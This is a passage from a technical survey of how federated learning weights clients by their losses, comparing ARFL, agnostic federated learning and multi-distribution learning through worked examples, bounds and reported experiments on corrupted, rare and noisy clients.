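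The theorem does not explain this value either. With λ = m, the penalty (m/2)V is half the skewness, so it stays the same when every client collects ten times as much data, even though the sampling error it is supposed to represent shrinks. If any client is excluded at this value of λ, the cut-off is more than 1 above the average loss of the included clients. No client can reach that cut-off if the loss is an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. Exclusion works for neural networks because their usual loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit. On shuffled labels from ten equally common classes, a model that has not memorised them has an average cross-entropy of at least ln 10 (about 2.3), and more if its predictions are confident.

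### Why a lower bound may only mean an easier client

The theorem bounds the risk on the mixture D_α, which changes with the weights. In the three-client example, going from pooled weights to those for λ = 500 lowers the weighted training loss from 0.353 to 0.313 because the average no longer includes client C, even though the model and its predictions are unchanged.

The bound for a fixed target also contains the discrepancy between the mixture and the target. ARFL's objective omits this term, the only one that penalises weights for moving the mixture away from the target. Li and colleagues' intended target is the pooled mixture of the clean clients, but they cannot measure the discrepancy without knowing which clients are clean.

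Li and colleagues also describe their theorem as a bound with respect to both the model and the weights, but they prove it only for fixed weights. The supremum in their appendix is over models only, so a bound that holds for all weights at once would need an extra term to account for learning the weights.

Making the bound hold for all weights would not solve the problem that the target distribution changes with the weights. The client-by-client bound already holds for all weights, and minimising it puts all the weight on one client. In the example this is client A, which has both the lowest loss and the most data. The resulting bound is valid for client A's distribution but gives no guarantee for the other clients.

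The corrupted client can even have the lowest loss. Suppose every example of client C carries the same wrong label. A model that always predicts this label has zero loss on C. With λ = 50 and all the weight on C, the objective is 50/(2 × 100) = 0.25. The model from the table reaches 0.325 at best, with all the weight on client A. Joint minimisation therefore favours the useless model. A larger λ prevents this in the example by increasing the penalty for relying on only 100 examples, but several clients with the same wrong label could together have enough examples to cause the same problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARFL cannot handle a high rate of such coordinated corruption. It also cannot handle clients that falsely report very low losses.

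The alternation can also make an early mistake permanent. Suppose two clients each have 1,000 examples with the same inputs, but one client's labels are all reversed. A model trained on either client alone has loss 0 on that client and loss 1 on the other. With λ = 500, the cut-off is then 0.5, so the other client can be excluded permanently. The losses are the same whichever client has the reversed labels.

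### What would make the method sound

Li and colleagues assume that corrupted clients do not collude and that corruption raises a client's loss under the best global model. As written, the second assumption compares a corrupted client with the same client before corruption. The algorithm compares different clients, so it needs a stronger assumption. Even after corruption, a client with easy data could have a lower loss than a clean client with hard data.

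A sufficient condition has two parts. First, the clean clients' distributions must be close to the target. Second, once the model has been trained on the clean clients, every clean client's loss must be below the cut-off L̄ + λ/M, and every corrupted client's loss must be at or above it, where L̄ is the clean clients' average loss and M is their number of examples. The weights then stay on the clean clients, and the missing mismatch term is at most the weighted average of their discrepancies from the target. If client C is the corrupted one in the example, any λ above 50 and up to 820 satisfies the second part. If C is clean but has difficult cases, the same λ still excludes it.

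This condition describes where the algorithm can safely converge, but does not ensure that it converges there. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves a full guarantee without trusted data, using distances between clients instead of losses. The guarantee requires that more than half of the clients are clean and that all the clean clients share the target distribution. The corrupted clients may hold any data, chosen with full knowledge of the others' data and of the algorithm. The learner computes the discrepancy between every pair of datasets and trusts a client if its dataset is close to at least half of the others. Any trusted client must then be close to at least one clean client, so its data can do little harm. Clean clients with enough examples are close to one another, so they pass the test.

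Let there be N clients with k examples each, a fraction β of them corrupted. For common model classes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess risk is then at most of order

1/√((1 − β)Nk) + β/√k.

With 100 clients, 100 examples each and 20 corrupted clients, the two terms are 0.011 and 0.020, compared with 0.1 for a clean client that trains alone. Adding clients shrinks only the first term. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid an error of order β/k in the worst case, no matter how many clients join. A learner that ignores which client each example came from does worse, since its error may stay above β/(8(1 − β)), about 3% here, however much data it has.

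This filter would reject the client whose examples all have one label, whereas ARFL might favour it. But ARFL can work when most clients are corrupted, as on FEMNIST, if the corrupted clients are inconsistent with one another and no single model fits them. Neither method has a guarantee for clean clients that differ substantially. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao that when clients share a labelling rule but have different inputs, a learner can robustly find a separate model for each client but not one model for all.

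### Later rules without trusted data

Xu, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation Weighting of Federated Learning via Generalization Bound Estimation*, also derive weights from a bound and need no proxy dataset (a small dataset that the server holds for checking models). For each client, they calculate upper and lower bounds on what the average squared loss would be if the client's distribution shifted by a given amount. The client's weight is the inverse of the gap between these bounds, summed over several amounts of shift. Both bounds depend only on the mean and variance of the client's squared training losses.

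A client with a narrow gap can still have bad data. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the shifts are small, the mean cancels and the gap is proportional to √(e(1 − e)), where e is the client's error rate. A client with a 90% error rate then gets the same weight as one with 10%, and more than one with 50%. In experiments with 20% noisy data, the rule raised FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.5% to 77.4% with ten clients and from 63.1% to 70.7% with 200. Xu and colleagues also combined the rule with FedDyn, a method that keeps each client's training from drifting away from the common model. The gains on CIFAR-10 were then at most 1.3 points, and accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 fell slightly in all five settings.

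ARFL's closest successor is the method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025). It also learns the model and the weights together from losses that the clients report. It caps each client's weight and the number of clients with positive weight, instead of penalising uneven weights. The server tentatively updates the model and asks the clients for their losses and gradients on the updated model. A client gains weight if its original gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new gradients, and loses weight if its loss is high. This takes two exchanges per round instead of one.

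Parsa and colleagues bound the resulting error, assuming that honest clients are a majority and do not differ too much. One term in the bound grows with the differences in loss between honest clients, and larger batches of data do not reduce it. They prove a separate result for attackers who also report false losses. On CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, 40% of them with flipped labels, the method reached 70.5% accuracy, against 62.2% for the best alternative. When each client's data were more concentrated in a few classes and the attackers sent reversed gradients, the lead was smaller, at 59.4% against 56.2%.

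Other recent rules add a second signal to the loss. *FedAgain* (2026), designed to identify kidney stones in endoscope images, lowers a client's weight if the model makes many errors on the client's own validation data or if the client's update diverges strongly. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) observe in *FedPCA* that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have high losses, and that the two ranges can overlap completely. They therefore also measure how well the model separates a client's examples into groups, which requires no labels. When the loss is high, the labels are probably wrong if the groups are well separated, and the data are probably just difficult if they are not.

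In one CIFAR-10 test of *FedPCA*, a tenth of the clients had noisy images, which served as the rare data, and a fifth had wrong labels. Wu, Yan and colleagues measured accuracy on clean and on noisy test images and reported the lower figure. *FedPCA* scored 79.8% when it discarded the data of clients suspected of having wrong labels, compared with 64.0% for FedAvg and 76.5% for the best combination of earlier methods. *FedPCA* also uses a training technique that favours flat minima of the loss, so the gain over FedAvg may not come from the weights alone. In these tests only clients with common data had wrong labels, which makes them easier to distinguish from clients with rare data.

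*A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026) prevents feedback between the model and the weights by computing the weights without using the model being trained. Each example gets a fixed trust score before training. The method divides each score by the federation-wide average, so a client whose labels look doubtful counts for less. If the average trust were 0.9 on clients A and B and 0.3 on client C, C's share of the total weight would fall from 6.7% to 2.3%.

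### Rules that test models on trusted data

*FedLBW* (Kundroo, Singh and Kim, 2026) weights each client by the inverse of its loss on a proxy dataset. ARFL tests the common model on each client's data, whereas in FedLBW the server tests each client's newly trained model on the same 1,000 examples, with equally many from each class. The target no longer changes with the weights, but it is now whatever the proxy dataset represents.

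The rule ignores sample counts and never excludes a client. If the models from clients A, B and C had losses of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90 on the proxy data, client C would get 15% of the weight, more than twice its pooled share. In tests with 100 clients, ten per round, the gain over FedAvg was largest when each client had only a few classes. In that case, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.6%, against 51.0% for FedAvg, with standard deviations of about three points over three runs. With the mildest imbalance, it was 77.3%, against 75.7%. Like Xu and colleagues, Kundroo and colleagues compare their rule mainly with methods that weight by sample count, so part of the gain may come simply from more even weights.

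Trusted data can also replace the assumption of an honest majority. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) group clients by loss, using trusted data on the server or one trusted client that acts as the server. Their method needs only an honest server and one honest client, and the number of malicious clients can be unknown. They prove that the distance from the optimum stays bounded even under strong attacks. In tests with flipped labels, reversed updates and added noise, the method outperformed the plain average, the median and Multi-Krum.

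## Weights for the worst mixture of clients

Weighting by closeness requires data from the target, and ARFL treats a high loss as a sign of corruption. Mohri and colleagues address a different gap in the server's knowledge. In agnostic federated learning (AFL), the server assumes that the clients' data are genuine, but it does not know in what proportions these kinds of data will occur once people use the model. It therefore fixes a set Λ of weight vectors that might describe the future population and trains for the worst of them. The quantity to minimise is the agnostic risk,

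L_Λ(h) = max over α in Λ of Σ_i α_i L_i(h).

Clients can also be groups of people, such as women and men in salary data. Mohri and colleagues call the aim of lowering the worst-off group's loss good-intent fairness. It counters the bias that arises when training favours large groups, but it cannot correct biased data, such as salaries that already reflect discrimination.

### What the pooled model can lose

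Pooled training can miss the best worst-case model however much data the clients have, as Mohri and colleagues show with a small example. Two clients hold equally many examples, all with the same input. Client 1's label is always 1, while client 2's label is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A model is then a single number q, the probability it assigns to label 1. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, so the expected risks are

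L_1(q) = ln(1/q) and L_2(q) = ½ ln(1/q) + ½ ln(1/(1 − q)).

Three quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so pooled training gives q = 3/4. The risks are then ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 on client 1 and ln(4/√3) ≈ 0.837 on client 2. The lowest possible worst-case risk is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which both clients have at q = 1/2. A larger q is worse for client 2, and a smaller q is worse for client 1. The pooled model's worst-case risk is therefore too high by

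ln(4/√3) − ln 2 = ln(2/√3) ≈ 0.144.

This calculation uses the true distributions, so more data would not close the gap.

The change that lowers client 2's risk raises client 1's by 0.405, and the average over both clients rises from 0.562 to 0.693. If only the error rate mattered, there would be no reason to replace the pooled model, because no model has a lower error rate on either client. The pooled model always predicts label 1, which is never wrong on client 1 and wrong half the time on client 2.

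For convex losses, the minimax theorem shows that AFL is still a way of choosing client weights. The model with the lowest worst-case risk also minimises the risk on the hardest mixture, which is the one whose lowest achievable risk is highest. In the example, the hardest mixture is client 2 alone, although its labels are coin tosses. AFL finds this mixture during training instead of fixing the weights beforehand.

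### A guarantee for every mixture

The covering argument gave a bound that holds for all weights at once, which is what AFL needs. Suppose the weighted empirical risk is within E of the expected risk for every model and every α in Λ. The largest values over Λ then also differ by at most E. If ĥ minimises the largest weighted empirical risk and h_Λ is the best model for the agnostic risk, it follows that

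L_Λ(ĥ) ≤ L_Λ(h_Λ) + 2E.

The bound has no mismatch term if the target is one of the mixtures in Λ. For other targets, Mohri and colleagues add B times the distance from the target to the nearest mixture, measured by summing absolute differences in probability.

Because the bound covers every mixture in Λ, E depends on the most uneven weights in Λ. If Λ is the full simplex, meaning all non-negative weights that sum to one, the largest value of V is 1/m_min, so the smallest client determines the sampling term. In the three-client federation, E is about as large as it would be with only client C's 100 examples. A million more examples from client A would not help, because a guarantee for every mixture must also cover client C alone.

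Grouping similar clients, as Mohri and colleagues recommend, tightens the bound. A group could be all phone users with the same native language, or all text typed in the same kind of app. Suppose 100 clients with 100 examples each form five groups of 2,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, the confidence term in the client-by-client bound falls from 0.19 to 0.03. But the guarantee then covers only the groups, and a client unlike the rest of its group can have a much higher risk.

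Another remedy is to restrict Λ. If Λ contains only weights with a skewness of at most 2, the three-client federation's effective sample size cannot fall below 750. Client C's weight can still reach 32%, almost five times its pooled share. An operator who considers some mixtures more likely than others can add the logarithm of each mixture's prior probability to the cross-entropy loss, so that unlikely mixtures have less influence.

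### The objective and its chi-squared penalty

Limiting the skewness restricts the weights to a region around the pooled weights p_i = m_i/m. Mohri and colleagues replace this limit with a penalty and solve

min over h, max over α in Λ, of L̂_α(h) + γ‖h‖ − μχ²(α‖p).

The norm ‖h‖ keeps the model simple, and γ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The χ² term has a minus sign because α is chosen to maximise the objective. Weights far from the pooled ones are therefore chosen only if they raise the loss enough to offset the penalty.

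For a fixed model and the full simplex, the maximising weights have a simple form. At the maximum, L̂_i − 2μ(α_i − p_i)/p_i is the same for every client with positive weight. If all the weights are positive, then

α_i = p_i · [1 + (L̂_i − L̄)/(2μ)],

where L̄ is the pooled average loss. This is ARFL's formula with the sign reversed, so a client with above-average loss now gains weight. Substituting these weights back gives the value of the maximum, leaving out the norm term:

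L̄ + (1/(4μ)) Σ_i p_i (L̂_i − L̄)².

With a moderate penalty, AFL is therefore pooled training with an added term that grows as the clients' losses become more unequal. Suppose again that the current model has losses of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90 on clients A, B and C.

| μ | Weights for A, B, C | Effective sample size | Weighted training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 1,500 | 0.353 |
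| 0.5 | 0.63, 0.27, 0.10 | 1,468 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.49, 0.26, 0.25 | 971 | 0.462 |
| 0.02 | 0, 0.07, 0.93 | 115 | 0.863 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 100 | 0.900 |

At μ = 0.1, client C has almost four times its pooled weight, and the federation keeps about two thirds of its effective sample size. Without a penalty, the 1,400 examples of the other two clients have no weight for this model, though they can regain weight as training lowers client C's loss.

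### Descent on the model, ascent on the weights

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, so is its maximum over the weights, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Mohri and colleagues solve the problem with the Stochastic-AFL algorithm. They describe it without the penalties, which add only simple terms to the gradients. Each step goes as follows.

1. Draw one random example from every client, and average the gradients of their losses with weights α_i. This estimates how the weighted loss changes with the parameters.
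2. Draw one client at random and then one of its examples. Record N times the loss on this example for that client, and zero for all the others. This estimates the gradient with respect to the weights, because the derivative of Σ_i α_i L̂_i with respect to α_i is just L̂_i.
3. Move the parameters a small step down their gradient and the weights a small step up theirs.
4. If the parameters or weights have left their allowed sets, replace them with the nearest allowed point.

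The output is the average of the parameters over all T steps. For convex losses with bounded parameters and gradients, its largest weighted training loss exceeds the minimum by order 1/√T in expectation. The estimate in step 2 has a variance of up to N²B², so it is noisy when there are many clients. Using one example from every client reduces this variance by a factor of N. Step 1 can instead pick one client, with probability α_i, and use a single example from it. This needs about 1/N of the computation, but differences between clients add to the noise.

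Mohri and colleagues tested AFL on three tasks, using the full simplex each time. The Adult task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. One client held the 413 people with doctorates and the other held the remaining 32,148. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, each of three clients held one kind of garment. The language task combined film dialogue with written documents. The figures for the first two tasks are percentage accuracies, averaged over 50 runs. The figures for the language task are perplexities (the exponential of the cross-entropy), where lower is better.

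| Test data | Pooled training | AFL | Trained on this client only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: doctorate | 69.6 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| Adult: no doctorate | 82.2 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Fashion: shirts | 71.2 | 74.5 | – |
| Fashion: pullovers | 87.8 | 87.6 | – |
| Fashion: T-shirts and tops | 86.2 | 84.9 | – |
| Language: documents | 97.0 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| Language: dialogue | 62.5 | 78.5 | 61.0 |

AFL improved the worst result in every task, but its effect on the other clients varied. On the clothing pictures, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.3%, although the results for shirts varied by six to eight points between runs. In the language task, perplexity fell by 11% on documents and rose by 26% on dialogue. The Adult result is the hardest to defend if future users resemble the training data, because AFL would then correct about 8 predictions for people with doctorates and introduce about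 660 errors for everyone else. None of the tests had more than three clients, so they do not show how AFL performs with many small clients, where the bound is weakest.

### Choosing where to sample next

AFL's guarantee assumes that the datasets are fixed. In multi-distribution learning, the learner can instead choose during training which client to sample next, and researchers study how many examples it needs in total. As in AFL with the full simplex, the aim is a model whose highest risk on any client is within ε of the lowest achievable. A learner that collects enough examples to learn each of the N clients' tasks separately needs about dN/ε² in total, where d is the VC dimension. The rates here omit constants and logarithms.

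This line of research began with *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017), which considers hospitals that have different patients but want a common classifier. The paper assumes that some classifier in the class is right on every client, so learning a single client's task takes only about d/ε examples. If each client may have its own classifier, the learner can proceed in rounds. In each round, it trains on an equal mixture of the remaining clients until the average error is at most ε/4. At least half of these clients must then have an error of at most ε/2, since otherwise the average would be higher. The learner tests the classifier on a small sample from each client, keeps it for the clients where it is good enough, and repeats the procedure with the rest. Each round at least halves the number of remaining clients, so seven rounds are enough for 100 clients.

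A single classifier for all clients is harder to obtain, because a classifier from a later round may be poor for clients that dropped out earlier. Blum and colleagues therefore continue to sample all clients and train a number of classifiers proportional to ln N, ensuring that at least 60% of them have an error of at most ε/6 on each client. The final prediction is a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least a sixth of the classifiers that meet this bound for the client are wrong, so its error is at most ε. If there are no more clients than the VC dimension, this takes about ln² N times as many examples as learning one client's task, instead of N times as many. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) reduced the factor to ln N in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*.

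Usually no classifier is right on every client. For this general case, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, treat learning as a game between a player who chooses models and an adversary who chooses client weights. Both use the Hedge rule, which multiplies each option's weight by an exponential of its latest result. The two players need different data. To compare all models on the current mixture, one example from that mixture is enough. To compare all clients under the current models, the adversary needs one example from each client, but it can reuse these N examples for N rounds. The cost therefore averages two examples per round. For a finite class of |H| models, the total is of order

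(ln|H| + N ln(N/δ))/ε².

The number of samples needed to choose a model is now added to the number needed to check the clients, instead of multiplied by it. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also prove that no method can do substantially better.

Finding a tight bound took longer for classes with infinitely many models but finite VC dimension. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) posed this as an open problem when the best upper bound still had an extra term, the smaller of dN/ε and d/ε⁴. Two papers then removed that term. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) proved a bound of (d + N)/ε², which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) independently proved the same rate times a factor that grows more slowly than any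 power of N/ε. With d = 100, N = 100 and ε = 0.1, dN/ε² is 1,000,000 and (d + N)/ε² is 20,000.

### Why adaptive sampling saves so much

The sum V, which determines the sampling error, explains most of the saving. Let n_i be the number of examples collected from client i so far. Because the weights sum to one,

V = Σ_i α_i²/n_i ≤ max_i α_i/n_i.

If n_i ≥ α_i n for every client i and some number n, then V is at most 1/n, however uneven the weights are. In a fixed federation, V grows as AFL moves the weights away from the sample proportions. A learner that can request more data can instead collect samples in proportion to the weights. For an error of ε on all models and all weights at once, n must be of order (d + N)/ε². As in the covering argument, the d comes from the choice among models and the N from the choice among weight vectors.

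Zhang, Zhan and colleagues reuse all the examples collected for training the model, so each client has to supply examples in proportion to the highest weight it ever receives. The total is n times the sum of these highest weights. That sum could be as large as N if every client in turn received all the weight. The main step of their proof shows that under the Hedge rule the sum grows only like a power of a logarithm. A client needs about 1/ε² rounds to rise from an eighth of the total weight to a quarter, and the whole procedure lasts only a logarithmic factor longer. No more than eight clients can have at least an eighth of the weight at once, so few clients ever reach a quarter. A more careful version of this argument covers smaller weights.

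This training produces a random choice among the models from all the rounds. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that finding one fixed model from the class can still take about dN/ε² examples. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao offer a majority vote as a fixed alternative, but they guarantee only that its worst error is at most twice the best achievable one, plus ε. For convex losses over a convex set of parameters, they obtain a single model with the full guarantee.

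A federation with fixed datasets often cannot use the fast rate. Suppose one of 100 clients has a difficult task that takes 1,000 examples to learn, the others need ten each, and nobody knows which client has the difficult task. A learner that must set the sample sizes in advance has to collect 1,000 examples from every client, or 100,000 in total. A learner that can sample twice can take ten from each client, find the one it has not learned, and collect 1,000 more there, for a total of 2,000. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) builds its lower bounds from cases like this, with more levels of difficulty when the learner has more rounds of sampling.

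They also show that a few rounds of sampling achieve much of the saving. If some classifier classifies every client's data correctly, a learner without adaptive sampling needs about dN/ε examples. Three rounds reduce this to about (d√N + N)/ε, and a number of rounds proportional to ln N gives the best rate, (d + N)/ε. In the general case, about √N rounds are enough for the best rate. The best known method without adaptive sampling needs dN/ε² examples in that case.

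Phones that produce new text every day could supply data in rounds, but a hospital with 100 past patients of the relevant kind cannot supply more on request. A federation of such hospitals can use the adaptive method only if each client already holds as many examples as its highest weight requires. Any client might turn out to be the difficult one, so to be safe every client would need about d/ε² examples, which brings the total back to dN/ε².

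A learner can still use the weights to choose stored examples for each training step. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao compared group DRO, the standard way to apply worst-case weights to fixed data divided into groups, with their own method. Group DRO samples all groups evenly and multiplies their losses by the weights, while the new method samples more often from groups with larger weights. With standard settings, the new method raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.9% to 86.4% on bird photographs, from 41.7% to 88.9% on faces and from 66.6% to 70.3% on sentence pairs. With early stopping, however, it reached only 43.1% on sentence pairs, compared with 77.7% for group DRO. Both methods used the same data, so the gains come from how training uses the examples, not from a larger sample.

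### Allowing for error within each client

AFL trains for the worst mixture of the clients' observed data, but a small dataset may represent its client's distribution poorly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data*, guard against both the worst mixture and unrepresentative data. They draw a ball around each client's data that contains all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance, and they require the model to do well on every mixture of distributions from these balls. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one into the other.

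A model's worst-case loss can be found by computing the highest loss over each client's ball separately and taking the largest. Let Ĵ be the lowest worst-case loss that any model achieves. If every ball contains its client's true distribution, the chosen model's true risk on the unknown mixture lies between Ĵ − K(2r + Δ) and Ĵ. Here r is the largest radius, Δ is the largest distance between two clients' distributions, and K limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. More data allow a smaller r but do not change Δ.

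The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of clients or features grows. If each ball has a 95% chance of containing the true distribution, the chance that all of them do is 77% for five clients and below 1% for 100. Liu and colleagues give a higher chance for clients that are nearly alike, because one ball may then contain every client's distribution. The radius needed for a given chance shrinks slowly with sample size when the data have many dimensions. With 20 dimensions, it falls as m_i^(−1/20), so halving it takes about a million times as much data. The client with the widest ball, often the one with the least data, again determines the result.

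Liu and colleagues make the problem solvable by replacing the balls with a penalty for moving data. In each round of their algorithm, BiDRO-FL, a client picks one of its examples and shifts it to maximise the penalised loss, which is the loss minus the penalty. The client takes a gradient step on the shifted example and returns its parameters and the penalised loss. The server averages the parameters using the current weights, then moves weight towards clients with high penalised loss. For convex losses, the training objective approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T, up to an error from solving the shifting step approximately. The guarantee about the true risk applies to the version with balls, and Liu and colleagues set the penalties in the experiment by hand.

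That experiment is a simulated regression with three features and five clients, each with between 30 and 300 examples. Two clients record their features with a systematic error, and all five add some noise. On clean test data, the mean squared error was 0.0047 for BiDRO-FL, 0.0057 for a variant with the same penalty for every client, and 0.0132 for AFL. The comparison favours BiDRO-FL because Liu and colleagues drew the test data from the mixture given by BiDRO-FL's final weights, and because they ran AFL with a step size ten times smaller for the same number of rounds.

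## Whether a client with high loss should count for more or for less

ARFL lowers the weight of a client with high loss, and AFL raises it, although both compute the weights from the same losses with almost identical formulas. They treat the client differently because the methods are based on different assumptions about why its loss is high.

### One penalty with two signs

Li and colleagues penalise uneven weights by (λ/2)V, and Mohri and colleagues by μχ²(α‖p). Since mV = 1 + χ²(α‖p), the two penalties agree up to a constant when λ = 2μm. Leaving out AFL's norm term, the training problems are then

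ARFL: min over h, min over α of L̂_α(h) + μχ²(α‖p),

AFL: min over h, max over α of L̂_α(h) − μχ²(α‖p).

For a fixed model, and as long as no weight is zero, the solutions are

ARFL: α_i = (m_i/m) · [1 − (L̂_i − L̄)/(2μ)],

AFL: α_i = (m_i/m) · [1 + (L̂_i − L̄)/(2μ)],

where L̄ is the pooled average loss. In the three-client federation, with losses of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90 and 2μ = 1, L̄ is 0.353. Client C's weight is 0.03 under ARFL and 0.10 under AFL, and its pooled weight of 0.067 lies exactly halfway between.

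AFL and ARFL move each client's weight the same distance from its pooled weight, so both methods have the same effective sample size, 1,468 here. The sampling term is therefore the same for both, and the choice between them depends on the mismatch with the target. As the previous section showed, AFL in effect adds a penalty for unequal losses to the pooled average loss, while ARFL subtracts the same amount. Between two models with equal average loss, AFL therefore favours the one whose losses differ less between clients, and ARFL favours the other.

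The symmetry ends when a weight reaches zero. ARFL excludes client C once 2μ falls to 0.547, the difference between C's loss and the average. AFL keeps all three clients until 2μ falls to 0.053, when it excludes client A.

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, express the same choice as the sign of a single number t. They minimise (1/t) ln[(1/m) Σ_j exp(tℓ_j)], where ℓ_j is the loss on example j. This approaches the average loss as t nears 0, the largest loss as t grows, and the smallest as t becomes very negative. Applied to whole clients, tilting makes client i's weight proportional to (m_i/m) exp(tL̂_i). For small t, this matches AFL's formula with t = 1/(2μ) and ARFL's with t = −1/(2μ). Client C's weight is 0.11 at t = 1 and 0.04 at t = −1.

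The user has to choose the sign of the tilt. Li, Beirami and colleagues use a negative tilt to suppress outliers and a positive one to treat groups fairly. They also tilt at two levels when the data has both noisy examples and unbalanced classes. A federation could use the two levels to suppress outliers within each client while raising the weight of high-loss clients. That would help if every client had a few bad labels, but not if one client's labels were all bad.

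*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the two signs by when the distribution changes. If the population changes after training, the learner should prepare for the worst change, which leads to a maximum over distributions. If the data was corrupted before training, the learner can try to recover a plausible clean distribution, which leads to a minimum. On this account, AFL suits a federation with sound data but uncertain future users. ARFL suits one with known users but corrupted data, though many federations have both problems.

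The minimising version has the weaker justification. According to *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024), it is not robust in the classical sense, and the argument for it is that it resembles established robust procedures. This description fits ARFL, because its bound covers only the mixture that the weights define.

### What a high loss can mean

Let h_i be the best model in the class for client i. The client's expected risk under a shared model h splits into two parts:

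L_i(h) = [L_i(h) − L_i(h_i)] + L_i(h_i).

The bracket is the excess loss, or regret, which a different model could remove. The last term is the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach on this client. The usual explanations for a high loss affect different parts, typically as follows for error rates.

| Cause of the high loss | Excess loss | Lowest achievable loss | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
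| Labels shuffled at random | Low | High | Exclude the client |
| Labels wrong in a consistent way | High | Low | Exclude the client or correct its labels |
| Outcomes that are hard to predict | Low | High | Do not raise the weight because of the loss |
| Rare but valid population | High | Low | Raise the weight if the target includes it |
| Model not yet trained enough | High | Low | Train longer |

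Raw loss does not distinguish between any of the five cases. Splitting the loss separates shuffled labels from a rare population, but it does not separate a rare population from consistently wrong labels.

In the *FedPCA* experiments on brain scans, Wu and colleagues tracked the weights of clients with rare data and of clients with wrong labels. A method that favours poorly served clients raised the weights of both groups, and adding a filter against wrong labels lowered both. The loss also depends on when the server measures it. Networks tend to learn the correct labels first, so wrongly labelled examples have high losses early in training. Rare data also have high losses at that stage because the model has seen few such examples.

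### Two federations with the same losses

Suppose a federation must choose between two models, f and g. Clients A and B treat common patients, and client C treats a kind of patient who will make up half of the target population. Training error rates equal expected error rates, so there is no sampling error. Model f's predictions differ from 10% of the recorded labels at A and B and 60% at C. For model g, the figures are 15% at A and B and 10% at C.

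In the first federation, all labels are correct. The second has exactly the same records, but client C's software reversed every diagnosis when storing it. In the second federation, a model whose predictions differ from 10% of C's records is therefore wrong about 90% of C's patients.

| | Model f | Model g |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded error, clients A and B | 10% | 15% |
| Recorded error, client C | 60% | 10% |
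| True error on the target, C's labels correct | 35% | 12.5% |
| True error on the target, C's labels reversed | 25% | 52.5% |

Weighted training picks g if client C's weight is above 1/11, and f if it is below. Client C's weight should therefore be above 1/11 in the first federation and below 1/11 in the second. Pooled training, which gives C a weight of 1/15, picks f in both federations, as does ARFL with 2μ = 0.5. AFL picks g in both. Each method is right in only one federation, because each model has the same loss on each client in both federations.

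We therefore cannot tell from the losses alone whether client C should count for more or for less. Because the records are identical, any other rule that uses only the training data must also give the same answer in both federations. Outside information, such as independent checks on five of client C's patients, could distinguish the two. Model g is correct for 90% of client C's patients in one federation and 10% in the other, so whether it is correct for most of the five would identify the federation with an error probability below 1%.

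This example is extreme, because in many federations a corrupted client's records differ from a rare client's. The remedies below use such differences, and each needs an assumption that we cannot confirm from the losses.

### Subtracting the best achievable loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimise the largest excess loss instead of the largest loss. One of their examples involves estimating an average under squared loss, where the only candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. Source 1 always produces 0.1, and source 2 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.

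| Estimate | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, because this lowers the loss on the noisy source from 0.29 to 0.26, even though it raises the loss on the other source by 0.21. Minimising the largest excess loss selects 0.3.

The remedy changes the answer even more in the cross-entropy example from Mohri and colleagues, in which client 1's label is always 1 and client 2's labels are coin tosses. AFL gave label 1 a probability of q = 1/2. Subtracting client 2's lowest achievable loss, ln 2, moves the answer to q = 4/5, where both clients have an excess loss of ln(5/4) ≈ 0.223. Weighted training reaches q = 4/5 with weights of 0.6 on client 1 and 0.4 on client 2. Once the noise is subtracted, client 2, which has the higher loss, should therefore count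 for slightly less than the half it gets in pooled training.

Excess loss can also mislead, as Agarwal and Zhang show with three models. The first has losses of 0 and 1 on two sources, the second 0.5 and 0.9, and the third just over 0.5 and 0.4. The lowest achievable losses on the two sources are 0 and 0.4, so the models' largest excess losses are 0.6, 0.5 and just over 0.5. Minimising the largest excess loss therefore selects the second model, although the third is almost as good on source 1 and far better on source 2. This happens because excess loss on source 1 is measured against a loss of zero, which only the first model achieves, and that model is useless on source 2. A model that overfits one client could accidentally create a similar baseline.

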